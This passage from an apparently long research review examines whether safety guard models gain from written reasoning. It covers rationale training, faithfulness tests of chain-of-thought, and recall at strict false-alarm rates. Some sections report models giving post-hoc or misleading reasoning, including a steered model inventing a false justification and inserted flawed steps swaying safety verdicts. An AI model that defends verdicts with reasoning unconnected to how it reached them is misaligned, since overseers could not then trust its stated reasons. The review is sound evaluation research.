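Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap but made each token depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people trying not to think of a white bear, who have to keep the bear in mind to do so. Their explanation is a guess, but the measurement doesn't depend on it. In their own method, the model first lists steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", describing each briefly without giving results, and then writes the full reasoning from that list. This method reduced all three scores.

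They also tested whether better reasoning makes better training data. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, models trained on 16,000 examples scored 44.0 when the teacher had seen the answers and 45.2 when it had reasoned without them. With a different teacher, the gap was 2.4 points. Training on reasoning from the outline method gave 48.2, and first fine-tuning the teacher to use outlines raised this to 55.1. But telling the teacher to hide the answer also raised the score a little, to 45.5, even though it had made the writing more dependent on the answer. The three measures are therefore only a rough guide to which reasoning is worth training on.

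The problem may be smaller for guards because the teacher has much less to copy. A chat answer can run to hundreds of words, while a safety label contains at most one bit of information. Recoverability also means something different here, since any good rationale for "unsafe" should make that label easy to predict. None of these studies compared guards trained on the same items with rationales from a teacher that saw the labels and from one that didn't, so the size of the effect for guards is unknown.

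### Rewarding a model's own reasoning

An alternative is to let the model write its own reasoning and reward it for the result. Saha and colleagues did this to detect harmful combinations of images and captions, after fine-tuning on written rationales had lowered scores on three of their four test sets. Their method, CHIL, first trains a vision-language model on labels alone. The model then makes several attempts at each item, each time describing the evidence, drawing an inference and giving a verdict. Training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the average for that item.

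An attempt scores +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A second language model adds points if the reasoning cites evidence from both the image and the text, derives a meaning from the two together, and supports the verdict. Good reasoning adds fewer points when the verdict is wrong, so that a fluent defense of a mistake scores lower than a correct answer.

Saha and colleagues trained three models on each of four datasets and tested each trained model on the other three datasets. They report an average gain of 2.5 macro-F1 over the same models after training on labels but before any training with rewards, with improvements in all 27 tests included in the average. That average leaves out the nine tests of models trained on Facebook Hateful Memes, where scores fell in seven. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-VL's score on MuPHI fell from 66.5 to 49.6. Over all 36 tests, the average gain is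 well under one point. Saha and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes may have caused the drops, which is possible, but a developer can't always know in advance that a dataset has this problem.

CHIL's gain over the baseline also can't be credited to the reward for good reasoning alone, because CHIL adds further training, a reward for right verdicts, and reasoning text at run time as well. Saha and colleagues compared the full method with one that rewarded only right verdicts, and they attribute much of the improvement in classification to that reward. Adding the reward for good reasoning mainly raised the scores that a separate model gave the rationales when it compared them with human-edited ones, which suggests that this reward made the rationales more plausible.

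Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't always help either. Sreedhar and colleagues tried it with many settings on guards already trained on R1's rationales. Their best version gained a point on JailbreakBench answers but lost 1.1 points on average.

### When rationales lower accuracy

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how often training on rationales helps on tasks outside safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, with up to 20,000 examples each, once with labels alone and once with GPT-3.5's rationales before the labels. They kept only rationales that led to the right answer. Adding the rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Most of those 11 involved judgments about language, such as the topic of a news story or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

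They then replaced each rationale with an equally long string of meaningless tokens. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level on the tasks where rationales had lowered it, so the content of the rationales caused the harm, not the longer output. The extra tokens gave the model more computation before its answer, but that alone didn't make it more accurate than a label-only model. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing CoLaGuard's accuracy to its hidden steps.

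Zhu, Xu and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the label-only models got right and the rationale-trained models got wrong. In 57, the reasoning was illogical, and in 18 it was sensible but missed the point. For example, a model given a story about a software company's conference discussed business decisions and chose "Business", when the label was "Science/Technology". In another 23, the rationale merely restated the question. Only two had good reasoning followed by the wrong conclusion, so the errors came mostly from models following bad reasoning.

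Rationales helped more on tasks where label-only models did badly. The paper fits a line to this pattern, which it prints without the minus sign that its own plot requires:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy.

According to this line, rationales stop helping once a label-only model reaches about 84% accuracy. Many guards are already close to that level, which could help explain why their gains are so small. But the four mathematics tasks strongly influence the line, and none of the 18 tasks concerns safety. Wen and colleagues' label-only guard was 79.1% accurate on BeaverTails, so the line predicts that writing a rationale first would raise its accuracy by almost 4 points, but in their test it lowered accuracy by one point.

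## Does the reasoning text decide the verdict or defend it?

The reasoning a guard writes before its verdict may determine that verdict, or it may be post-hoc reasoning, which justifies a verdict the model had already reached. Average scores can't show which is happening. Sreedhar and colleagues' dual-mode Llama guard scored about the same on the standard tests with reasoning on and off. The text may have changed no verdicts, or it may have corrected about as many as it made wrong.

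A reasoning guard would probably give the same verdict on most items without its reasoning. Developers most often support this by citing the result that verdicts stay the same when the guard writes its reasoning again, but that result doesn't show what the guard would do without reasoning. When researchers have compared the same model with and without reasoning, the reasoning has often changed more verdicts than that result would suggest.

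Most of the tests go back to two papers from 2023. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models can give biased answers and defend them with convincing but misleading reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed. Researchers now use four main tests:

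| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Have the guard write new text for the same item | Whether the verdict depends on which text the guard happens to write | Text that pushes the verdict the same way every time |
| Forced verdict | Cut the text short and demand a verdict | When the verdict settles | Poor early verdicts from a guard that never learned to stop early |
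| Inserted error | Put a false step into the text | Whether text can override the guard's judgment | Whether the guard had already reached a verdict |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's internal state | How predictable the verdict is at that point | Whether the verdict would be the same without the text |

### Writing the text again

In a resampling test, the guard judges the same item several times, and random sampling varies its written reasoning each time. When Na tested a reasoning guard for text this way, taking a majority vote over several samples changed the verdict on only 5.08% of items. In the later study of guards for text and images, Na had GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model, write its reasoning five times per item. Two samples of reasoning for the same item led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images.

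These percentages are on different scales. Suppose a guard calls an item "unsafe" in 90% of its samples. A single verdict then disagrees with the majority 10% of the time, but two verdicts disagree with each other 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). On the pairwise measure that Na used for GuardReasoner-VL, the text guard's 5.08% would be between about 5% and 10%. The rates also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the texts vary. At temperature zero, the guard would write the same text and give the same verdict every time.

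The low rates don't establish Na's conclusion that the guard has in effect decided before it reasons, because reasoning could change the guard's first verdict in the same way every time. For example, a guard's first verdict on the lock-picking message might be "safe" because of the words "my own house", but it might change this to "unsafe" each time it writes out its reasoning, because it gets to the judge's order that the man stay away from the house. If something similar happened on 20% of items, the text would decide a fifth of the guard's verdicts, yet resampling would find no changes.

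If a verdict changes when the reasoning text is resampled, it must depend on the text in some way, but an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the text had no influence. The 5.08% is therefore closer to a minimum for the text's influence than a maximum.

In Na's argument, let *v*₀ be the verdict the guard would give from the item alone, and *v*₁ its verdict after writing. If these agree on at least a share 1 − *ε* of items, the text can correct a wrong *v*₀ on at most a share *ε* of items. Na estimates *ε* from the resampling rate, but resampling compares one *v*₁ with another rather than with *v*₀, which Na doesn't report for the reasoning guard. Na also argues that training pushes the guard's final verdict toward its first one. But the training method Na describes, from Liu and colleagues, rewards agreement with the correct label, which should push the guard away from its first verdict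 whenever that verdict is wrong.

Even if *ε* really were 5.08%, the text could still be valuable, because *ε* is a share of all items and not of the guard's mistakes. Suppose 10% of first verdicts are wrong. Na's formula for the errors that remain after reasoning is

(1 − *ε*) × Pr(*v*₀ wrong) = 0.949 × 10% ≈ 9.5%.

This assumes that the text overturns wrong verdicts no more often than right ones. Without that assumption, the minimum is

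Pr(*v*₀ wrong) − *ε* = 10% − 5.08% ≈ 4.9%.

So text that changes only one verdict in 20 could halve the guard's errors. The gains in the better same-base comparisons were two points or less, and fewer changed verdicts than Na observed could produce all of that gain.

Na also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning and whether its verdict was right, and treats a label-only guard as the limiting case, with reasoning of length zero. But a guard may write more about difficult items, where it is also more likely to be wrong, which could hide a benefit from longer reasoning. GuardReasoner-VL's outputs were about 238 tokens long, so variation around that length is weak evidence of what happens with no reasoning text. Na acknowledges that comparing the reasoning guard with the label-only guard isn't a controlled ablation, since they have different base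 models and training objectives.

### Cutting the text short

Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token, made the model give a verdict immediately, and recorded the probability it assigned to "unsafe". This gives a curve for each item, showing how that probability changes as the reasoning gets longer. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, Llama-3-8B without safety fine-tuning went from 9% "unsafe" at the start to 99% at the end. The reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one here, so it doesn't seem to have defended an existing verdict.

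The average curves also rose, both for models without safety fine-tuning and for the guard that Chegini and colleagues had fine-tuned on Liu and colleagues' data. By contrast, Na's probe gave a confidence of about 0.67 that the content was harmful, both early in the text and at the verdict.

Part of this difference could arise because Chegini and colleagues averaged only over false positives, the harmless items that the model ended up calling unsafe. The curve for each of these items has to end above 50%, so the average will rise unless the curves also start high. Suppose a guard gives each of 100 harmless items a 30% probability of being unsafe before it writes anything. Its reasoning then moves 30 of them to 100% and the other 70 to 0%. The average over all 100 items stays at 30%, while the average over the 30 false positives rises from 30% to 100%. A guard whose text decides many of its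 verdicts could therefore produce both a flat average like Na's and rising curves like Chegini and colleagues'.

But choosing only false positives doesn't explain the whole rise. If a guard had firmly settled every verdict before writing, its false positives would start near 100% and could barely rise. The curves are therefore good evidence that the model becomes more confident in these mistakes as it writes. They don't show how often the text changes a verdict, because an item that counts as "unsafe" throughout can still rise from 60% to 99%. To measure how often verdicts change, we would also need curves for the harmful items and for the harmless items that the model got right.

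The forced verdicts also have limits. Cutting the reasoning mid-sentence gives the fine-tuned guard an input unlike anything in its training, so its early verdicts may be unreliable. Near the end, the text may already contain the conclusion ("this request is therefore harmful"), which will raise the probability of that verdict even if the model reached it much earlier.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut reasoning short in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They studied whether these models comply with requests or refuse them, not how guard models classify content. They used four guard models to check whether each answer was a refusal.

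Ri and colleagues cut each reasoning text at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and generated eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals, and averaged the results. The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would average 0.875. All four models were below 0.2 after the first 20% of the text, and Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

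This measure has the same weakness as resampling. If all eight answers complied after 20% of the text and all eight refused after the whole text, the measure would be zero both times, even though the later text had reversed the decision. Ri and colleagues also tested different amounts of reasoning, and most models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests as they reasoned for longer.

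Their analysis of individual passages is more convincing. They looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, and found at least one switch in 15–34% of texts. For each switch, they generated 100 answers from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after. Depending on the model, 71–92% of switches had no statistically significant effect. In about three quarters of all switches, at least 95% of the answers generated before the switch already agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

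A passage that looks like a change of mind usually isn't one. But the answers from before an apparent switch also came after some reasoning, which may have determined them.

### Inserting a false step

If a false step in the reasoning changes a guard's verdict, that does not prove the guard was relying on its original reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show why in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging whether behavior is socially acceptable, and judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

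Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning changed answers more often, and on anachronisms it changed over half of every model's answers. Yet writing out reasoning raised accuracy on anachronisms by only about a point on average. These models mostly didn't need their reasoning to answer, but they followed misleading reasoning when given it. Cox and colleagues therefore argue that inserting a mistake tests whether the text can override an answer, and that removing the text tests more directly whether the model needed it.

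Reasoning text can also change safety decisions when it contains no mistakes. Ri and colleagues tested a defense that starts the model's reasoning with "Let's think about safety first." Adding that sentence made Olmo refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. It complied with 30.7% of harmful requests, down from 70.6%, and refused 49.1% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%.

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) examined what an inserted error does inside a model in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-4B playlist requests, some of which broke rules against harmful or hateful content. About halfway through the model's reasoning, they inserted a flawed step and let the model continue. For a playlist celebrating fascist history, for example, the flawed step was that musical taste is subjective and some people might find controversial songs inspiring.

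To track the flawed step's effect, Li and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states for unsafe and safe requests. This difference defines a direction in the model's internal space, and they measured how closely each reasoning step aligned with it. In what the paper calls hard cases, the flawed step changed this alignment for many later steps. In easy cases, the change was brief. They interpret this as evidence that the reasoning helps determine the verdict in hard cases but has little influence on it in easy ones.

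However, a case counts as "hard" here if the inserted error changes the model's output, and one of the hard examples is a simple request for classic rock tunes. An error that changes the output should also have a lasting effect inside the model, so the result is partly circular. The result also concerns whether an inserted step can override the model, which, as Cox and colleagues point out, is separate from whether the model had an answer beforehand. The easy cases are more informative because they show that a model can react internally to a false step and then recover.

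### Predicting the verdict from internal states

Na used a probe, which leaves the reasoning text unchanged. Na trained it on the guard's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the text. The probe's confidence was 0.67 both early and late, so Na concludes that the guard settles on its verdict before writing.

There are several problems with this. The earliest state comes from after the guard had started writing. If 0.67 is an average over many items, it could stay flat while individual items moved in opposite directions, as in the example with 100 harmless items. A probe may also pick up the subject of a prompt instead of the verdict. When the photographer asks where to stand to "shoot" a wedding, for instance, a probe might detect a mention of shooting throughout, even as the guard works out that the question is about photography.

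Cox and colleagues placed their probes better, at the last token before the reasoning begins. On social acceptability, the task closest to moderation, their probes predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.993 in every model. Writing reasoning changed accuracy on that task by −1.4 to +2.6 points. These results support Na's view that models can make such simple judgments before they write anything.

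But a probe can predict answers well even when the reasoning is doing a lot. These are Cox and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logic | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

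On the sports questions, the probe predicted the final answer very well, yet reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed 52% of the correct answers. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points, even though the probe had an AUC of 0.878.

This is possible because a probe predicts the answer the model will give after reasoning, which may differ from the answer it would give without reasoning. Before the guard writes about the lock message, its internal state might already encode that a judge has told the man to stay away. If the guard's reasoning reliably leads from that fact to "unsafe", a probe could learn to predict "unsafe" from it, even though the guard might still need to write the reasoning to reach that verdict.

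Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's internal state along the probe's direction while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. After one such push, the model made up a reason for its new, wrong answer, writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly and not only an earlier belief.

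Ri and colleagues trained their probe on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would comply or refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%. A classifier given only that first token did little better than chance, so the information came from the internal state. These models' decisions are largely predictable from the start, but the probe still gets a fair number of them wrong, and those might be the ones where reasoning helps most.

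### Counting corrected and spoiled verdicts

The most direct test is to have the same guard judge the same items with and without reasoning, then count the verdicts that change in each direction. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 30 | 120 | 150 |
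| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Reasoning changes 50 of this guard's 1,000 verdicts. It corrects 30 and makes 20 wrong, so accuracy rises from 85% to 86%. One could fairly call the reasoning mostly post-hoc, since it makes no difference to the other 950 verdicts, even though it accounts for the entire gain in accuracy.

The other tests could easily miss this. If the guard reaches the same conclusion every time it writes, resampling will show no changes. A probe that read the guard's first verdict perfectly would still predict its final verdict 95% of the time. Average accuracy shows only the net gain of 10 verdicts, but a developer would also want to know about the 20 spoiled ones, since the guard wouldn't have made those mistakes without the written reasoning.

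Counting changes on the same items also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the gain is

√(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.6 points. Even with a standard error of 0.7 points, a one-point gain could easily be due to chance, so a study of an effect this small would need several thousand items.

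Chegini and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B without safety fine-tuning wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items when it answered directly. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of these errors but got 63 harmless items wrong that it had previously judged correctly, for a net gain of 642 correct verdicts. They present this as an example of how reasoning raises accuracy.

But the counts leave out harmful items, and this model's overall accuracy was about two points lower with reasoning. If both sets of figures cover the same tests, reasoning must have made at least 642 more verdicts wrong than it corrected on harmful items. Reasoning changed many verdicts, mostly from "unsafe" to "safe", without making the model more accurate. Some of this may be due to the prompts, because the prompt that asked for reasoning also included sample rationales.

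For the guard that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned, we can use the accuracy in each mode to calculate the minimum share of verdicts that changed between modes. If accuracy differs by 10 points, at least 10% of verdicts must have changed, and the share is higher if new errors offset some corrections. The minimum is 9.7% for WildGuardTest answers, 11.0% for XSTest answers, 12.5% for HarmBench answers and 14.9% for OpenAI Moderation prompts.

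The largest of these figures is about three times the 5.08% that Na found by resampling, even though both guards learned from the same collection of rationales. It may be too high for guards in general, since the guard it came from had learned only to reason before giving a verdict.

Ri and colleagues made the same comparison for compliance and refusal. They generated 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without, and checked whether the majority decision changed. It changed for 3–30% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Thinking tended to make Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS refused more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

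Turning thinking off changed almost a third of decisions in some cases, though mainly by making a model stricter or more lenient overall. If the reasoning were post-hoc, only defending decisions the models had already made, turning it off should have changed almost nothing.

Sreedhar and colleagues' dual-mode guards would be well suited to this count, but their published results give only scores for each test set.

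## What does reasoning do when false alarms must be rare?

When false alarms must be rare, guards have usually caught less harmful content with reasoning than without it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reasoning cut the share of harmful items one guard caught from 40.0% to 13.8%. This kind of drop may not show up in average F1 or accuracy, which are measured at a single threshold that often produces far more false alarms than an operator could accept.

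### Setting the threshold

Chegini and colleagues point out that a guard that flags 10% of harmless requests could drive users away. They say deployed classifiers often have to keep that rate below 1%.

An operator can enforce such a limit using the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe". The operator has the guard score 10,000 harmless requests and sets the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it. The guard will then flag about 1% of similar harmless requests. It will catch only the harmful requests that score higher than about 99% of harmless ones, so only the order of the scores matters.

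### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

Chegini and colleagues compared nine models with and without reasoning on nine safety test sets, four of prompts and five of answers. Five were general-purpose models, three were trained to reason at length, and one was the Llama guard they had fine-tuned on Liu and colleagues' rationales. To get a score without reasoning, they started the model's output for it, up to the point where the label belongs, and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. With reasoning, they let the model finish its text first, then did the same. These are the average recall figures at a 1% false-positive rate:

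| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned as a guard | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| K2-Think | 16.1% | 39.8% |

Reasoning lowered the average for every model, though not on every test set. On Aegis, for instance, K2-Think caught 40.9% of harmful prompts with reasoning and 28.4% without.

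The fine-tuned guard has the largest gap between recall with and without reasoning, and fine-tuning created most of it. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B did about equally well either way. Training on rationales lowered its recall by 15.7 points with reasoning and raised it by 8.2 points without, even though it was trained only to reason before answering. The gap narrows as more false positives are allowed, but at a 5% false-positive rate the guard's recall was still only 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

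Operators could also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, and read the label probabilities from the same outputs for comparison:

| Score used for QwQ-32B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Confidence stated in words | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Stated confidence performed much worse than the label's probability when the model did not reason, but only slightly worse when it did. This is probably because stated numbers are coarse. If more than 1% of harmless items get the top number, no threshold can catch any harmful items and stay within the 1% false-alarm limit. Recall from stated confidence was zero on four test sets with reasoning and five without.

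These results don't contradict *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), which found that reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than ordinary models' did on knowledge questions. Stated confidence can match accuracy well on average and still fail to separate the few highest-scoring harmless items from the harmful ones.

Na found a gap of similar size between two different guards. At a 1% false-positive rate, the 395-million-parameter encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. But the encoder has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The recall of Na's label-only Llama guard at the same false-positive rate would have been a better comparison. Chegini and colleagues tested one model with and without reasoning, so their result is stronger evidence that reasoning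 itself lowers recall when false alarms must be rare.

### A million requests

Suppose a guard screens a million requests, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. With the fine-tuned guard's average rates, the results would be:

| Setting | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold of 0.5 | about 151,000 | 7,690 | 4.8% |
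| Reasoning, 1% false positives | 9,900 | 1,380 | 12.2% |
| No reasoning, 1% false positives | 9,900 | 4,000 | 28.8% |
| Reasoning, 0.1% false positives | 990 | 370 | 27.2% |
| No reasoning, 0.1% false positives | 990 | 1,980 | 66.7% |

At the default threshold, the reasoning guard catches over three quarters of the harmful requests but flags 15.3% of the harmless ones. That means blocking 151,000 legitimate requests out of a million, which few products could do. When the false alarm rate is held at 1%, the guard catches 2,620 more harmful requests with reasoning turned off, but it still misses 6,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests.

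The rates would be different on real traffic. They are averages over test sets with many difficult items, and Chegini and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set, while an operator might need one threshold for all traffic.

### Why mistakes look certain

After the fine-tuned guard reasons, most of its scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the scores for items it misclassifies. Without reasoning, more scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Na found that the reasoning guard for text and images gave even more extreme scores, with 99.8% at 0 or 1.

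A label-only guard might give a score of 0.3 to the photographer who asks where to stand to "shoot" a wedding, and 0.9 to someone who asks where to hide with a rifle. A threshold of 0.8 separates the two. But if a reasoning guard misreads the photographer's prompt and writes that he "seeks a concealed position near a crowd, so the request is harmful", its verdict only has to agree with that sentence, and both prompts may score 0.999. The score then reflects how clearly the text states a conclusion instead of the guard's initial uncertainty about the prompt.

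In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They took the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written, masked every mention of its final answer, and recalculated the probability of that answer. They then measured how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.141 with the original reasoning and 0.475 with the answer masked, close to the 0.498 the model got without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210. So most of the drop in the score came from the reasoning stating the answer.

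The same loss of detail occurs when language models grade other models' answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models grade answers from 1 to 9. They compared using the most likely grade with averaging all nine grades, weighted by their probabilities. Removing the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 2.6 points with the most likely grade and 6.6 points with the average. The average gained more because it uses the spread of probability across grades, which reasoning had mostly removed.

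A simple calculation shows how much order remains among the items the fine-tuned guard flags. Suppose the default threshold gives a false-positive rate *f* above 1% and a recall *R*. If the scores of the flagged items were in random order, keeping just enough of them to reach a 1% false-positive rate would give an expected recall of

*R* × 1% / *f*.

Applied to the fine-tuned guard with reasoning, this gives:

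| Test set | *f* | *R* | Recall at 1% if order were random | Measured recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 6.7% | 88.4% | 13.2% | 27.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 24.8% | 95.2% | 3.8% | 19.0% |
| BeaverTails, answers | 14.3% | 71.0% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 9.3% | 55.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| SafeRLHF, answers | 23.8% | 52.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| XSTest, answers | 17.9% | 97.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

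The scores still contain useful information on the two prompt sets, but they order the flagged WildGuardTest and SafeRLHF answers no better than chance. XSTest has only about 370 harmless answers, so the 1% limit allows three false alarms. With reasoning, the guard exceeded that limit at every threshold that caught even one harmful answer. Results on such a small set are fragile, but the same guard caught 78.2% of the harmful answers without reasoning.

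Na points out that rescaling the scores can't fix this because it leaves their order unchanged. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) makes the same point about scientific question answering, but also reports less crowding in the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 than in gpt-oss and Magistral. This may be because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reason through several options before choosing one. That explanation is untested, but it suggests that crowding depends partly on how developers train a model to reason.

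### When reasoning wins at a strict limit

The calculation also suggests that reasoning should help when a guard that reasons produces very few false alarms to begin with, because the operator then barely has to raise the threshold and crowding does little harm.

This happened on CovidQA, which Chegini and colleagues used to test hallucination detection. The model decides whether a source document supports the answer to a question. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Even if the answers flagged with reasoning had been ranked at random, it would have caught about 38% at that rate.

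DeepSeek-R1 and K2-Think also did much better with reasoning on CovidQA. But Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, caught 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without. Across all six hallucination test sets, QwQ-32B's average recall was 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without, so CovidQA was an exception.

### Combining the two modes, or asking for certainty

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is to run the model in both modes and average the two scores. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. On the safety sets, the average mostly preserved the recall of the mode without reasoning:

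| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

To see why this works, suppose the score with reasoning is always exactly 0 or 1, and call the score without reasoning *s*. The average is then (1 + *s*)/2 if the reasoning concludes "unsafe" and *s*/2 if it concludes "safe", so every item in the first group ranks above every item in the second. Crowding gives all the items in a group the same score with reasoning, so *s* determines their order.

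Averaging the two scores improves little on the direct score alone under a strict limit on false alarms, and it still requires writing the reasoning. The averaged score's accuracy was within a point of the better mode's or above it for all five models. These safety results come from models without safety fine-tuning, so they don't show how well averaging would work for the fine-tuned guard, which had the largest gap.

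The second remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction probably helps because the model applies the stricter standard while it is still reasoning, so it labels fewer harmless prompts "unsafe" with a score near 1. Even so, the models generally did better without reasoning.

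### Would averaging over several texts help?

A defender of reasoning guards could reply that these tests read the score after only one reasoning text. Let *x* be the item, *y* the verdict and *r* a reasoning text. The probability that a guard which reasons will give verdict *y* is

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*r* P(*r* | *x*) P(*y* | *x*, *r*).

This is an average over every text the guard might write, weighted by each text's probability. The usual score is P(*y* | *x*, *r*) for a single text, which is a poor estimate of the average if different texts lead to different verdicts. The guard may be uncertain about an item even though each text sounds confident.

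Suppose 98% of the guard's reasoning texts about a harmful prompt end in "unsafe", and 60% of those about a harmless prompt do too. With one text per prompt, both will usually score near 1. If the operator samples eight texts per prompt and flags only prompts for which all eight end in "unsafe", the harmful prompt is flagged 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time and the harmless one 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of the time. Averaging over several texts could therefore recover some of the lost ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones.

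But it can't help with a harmless prompt that the guard calls unsafe every time. Na's resampling suggests that such consistency is common, since two texts about the same item led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. If the guard gave each verdict half the time on some items and the same verdict every time on the rest, the uncertain items would make up 5% of the total. The others would keep a score near 0 or 1 no matter how many texts the guard wrote.

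The most direct test comes from search engines. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data, once with reasoning and once with labels alone, to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. They then ranked passages by the probability of "relevant". The reasoning model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, much as guards' scores do. In one case, the model wrote that a passage was "somewhat relevant" but concluded that the answer was "true", and it scored the passage 0.999, compared with 0.374 from the label-only model.

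They also averaged the reasoning model's scores over eight texts, which moved a fifth of its scores into the range between 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows ranking quality, where 100 is a perfect order among the top ten results:

| Version | MS MARCO (web search) | BRIGHT (harder queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with reasoning, one text | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained with reasoning, average of eight texts | 59.2 | 30.7 |
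| Trained with reasoning, reasoning turned off | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained on labels only | 62.4 | 31.0 |

Averaging improved the ranking on both benchmarks, as the formula predicts. But with reasoning turned off, the model ranked about as well without writing any text, and the label-only model ranked best on both.

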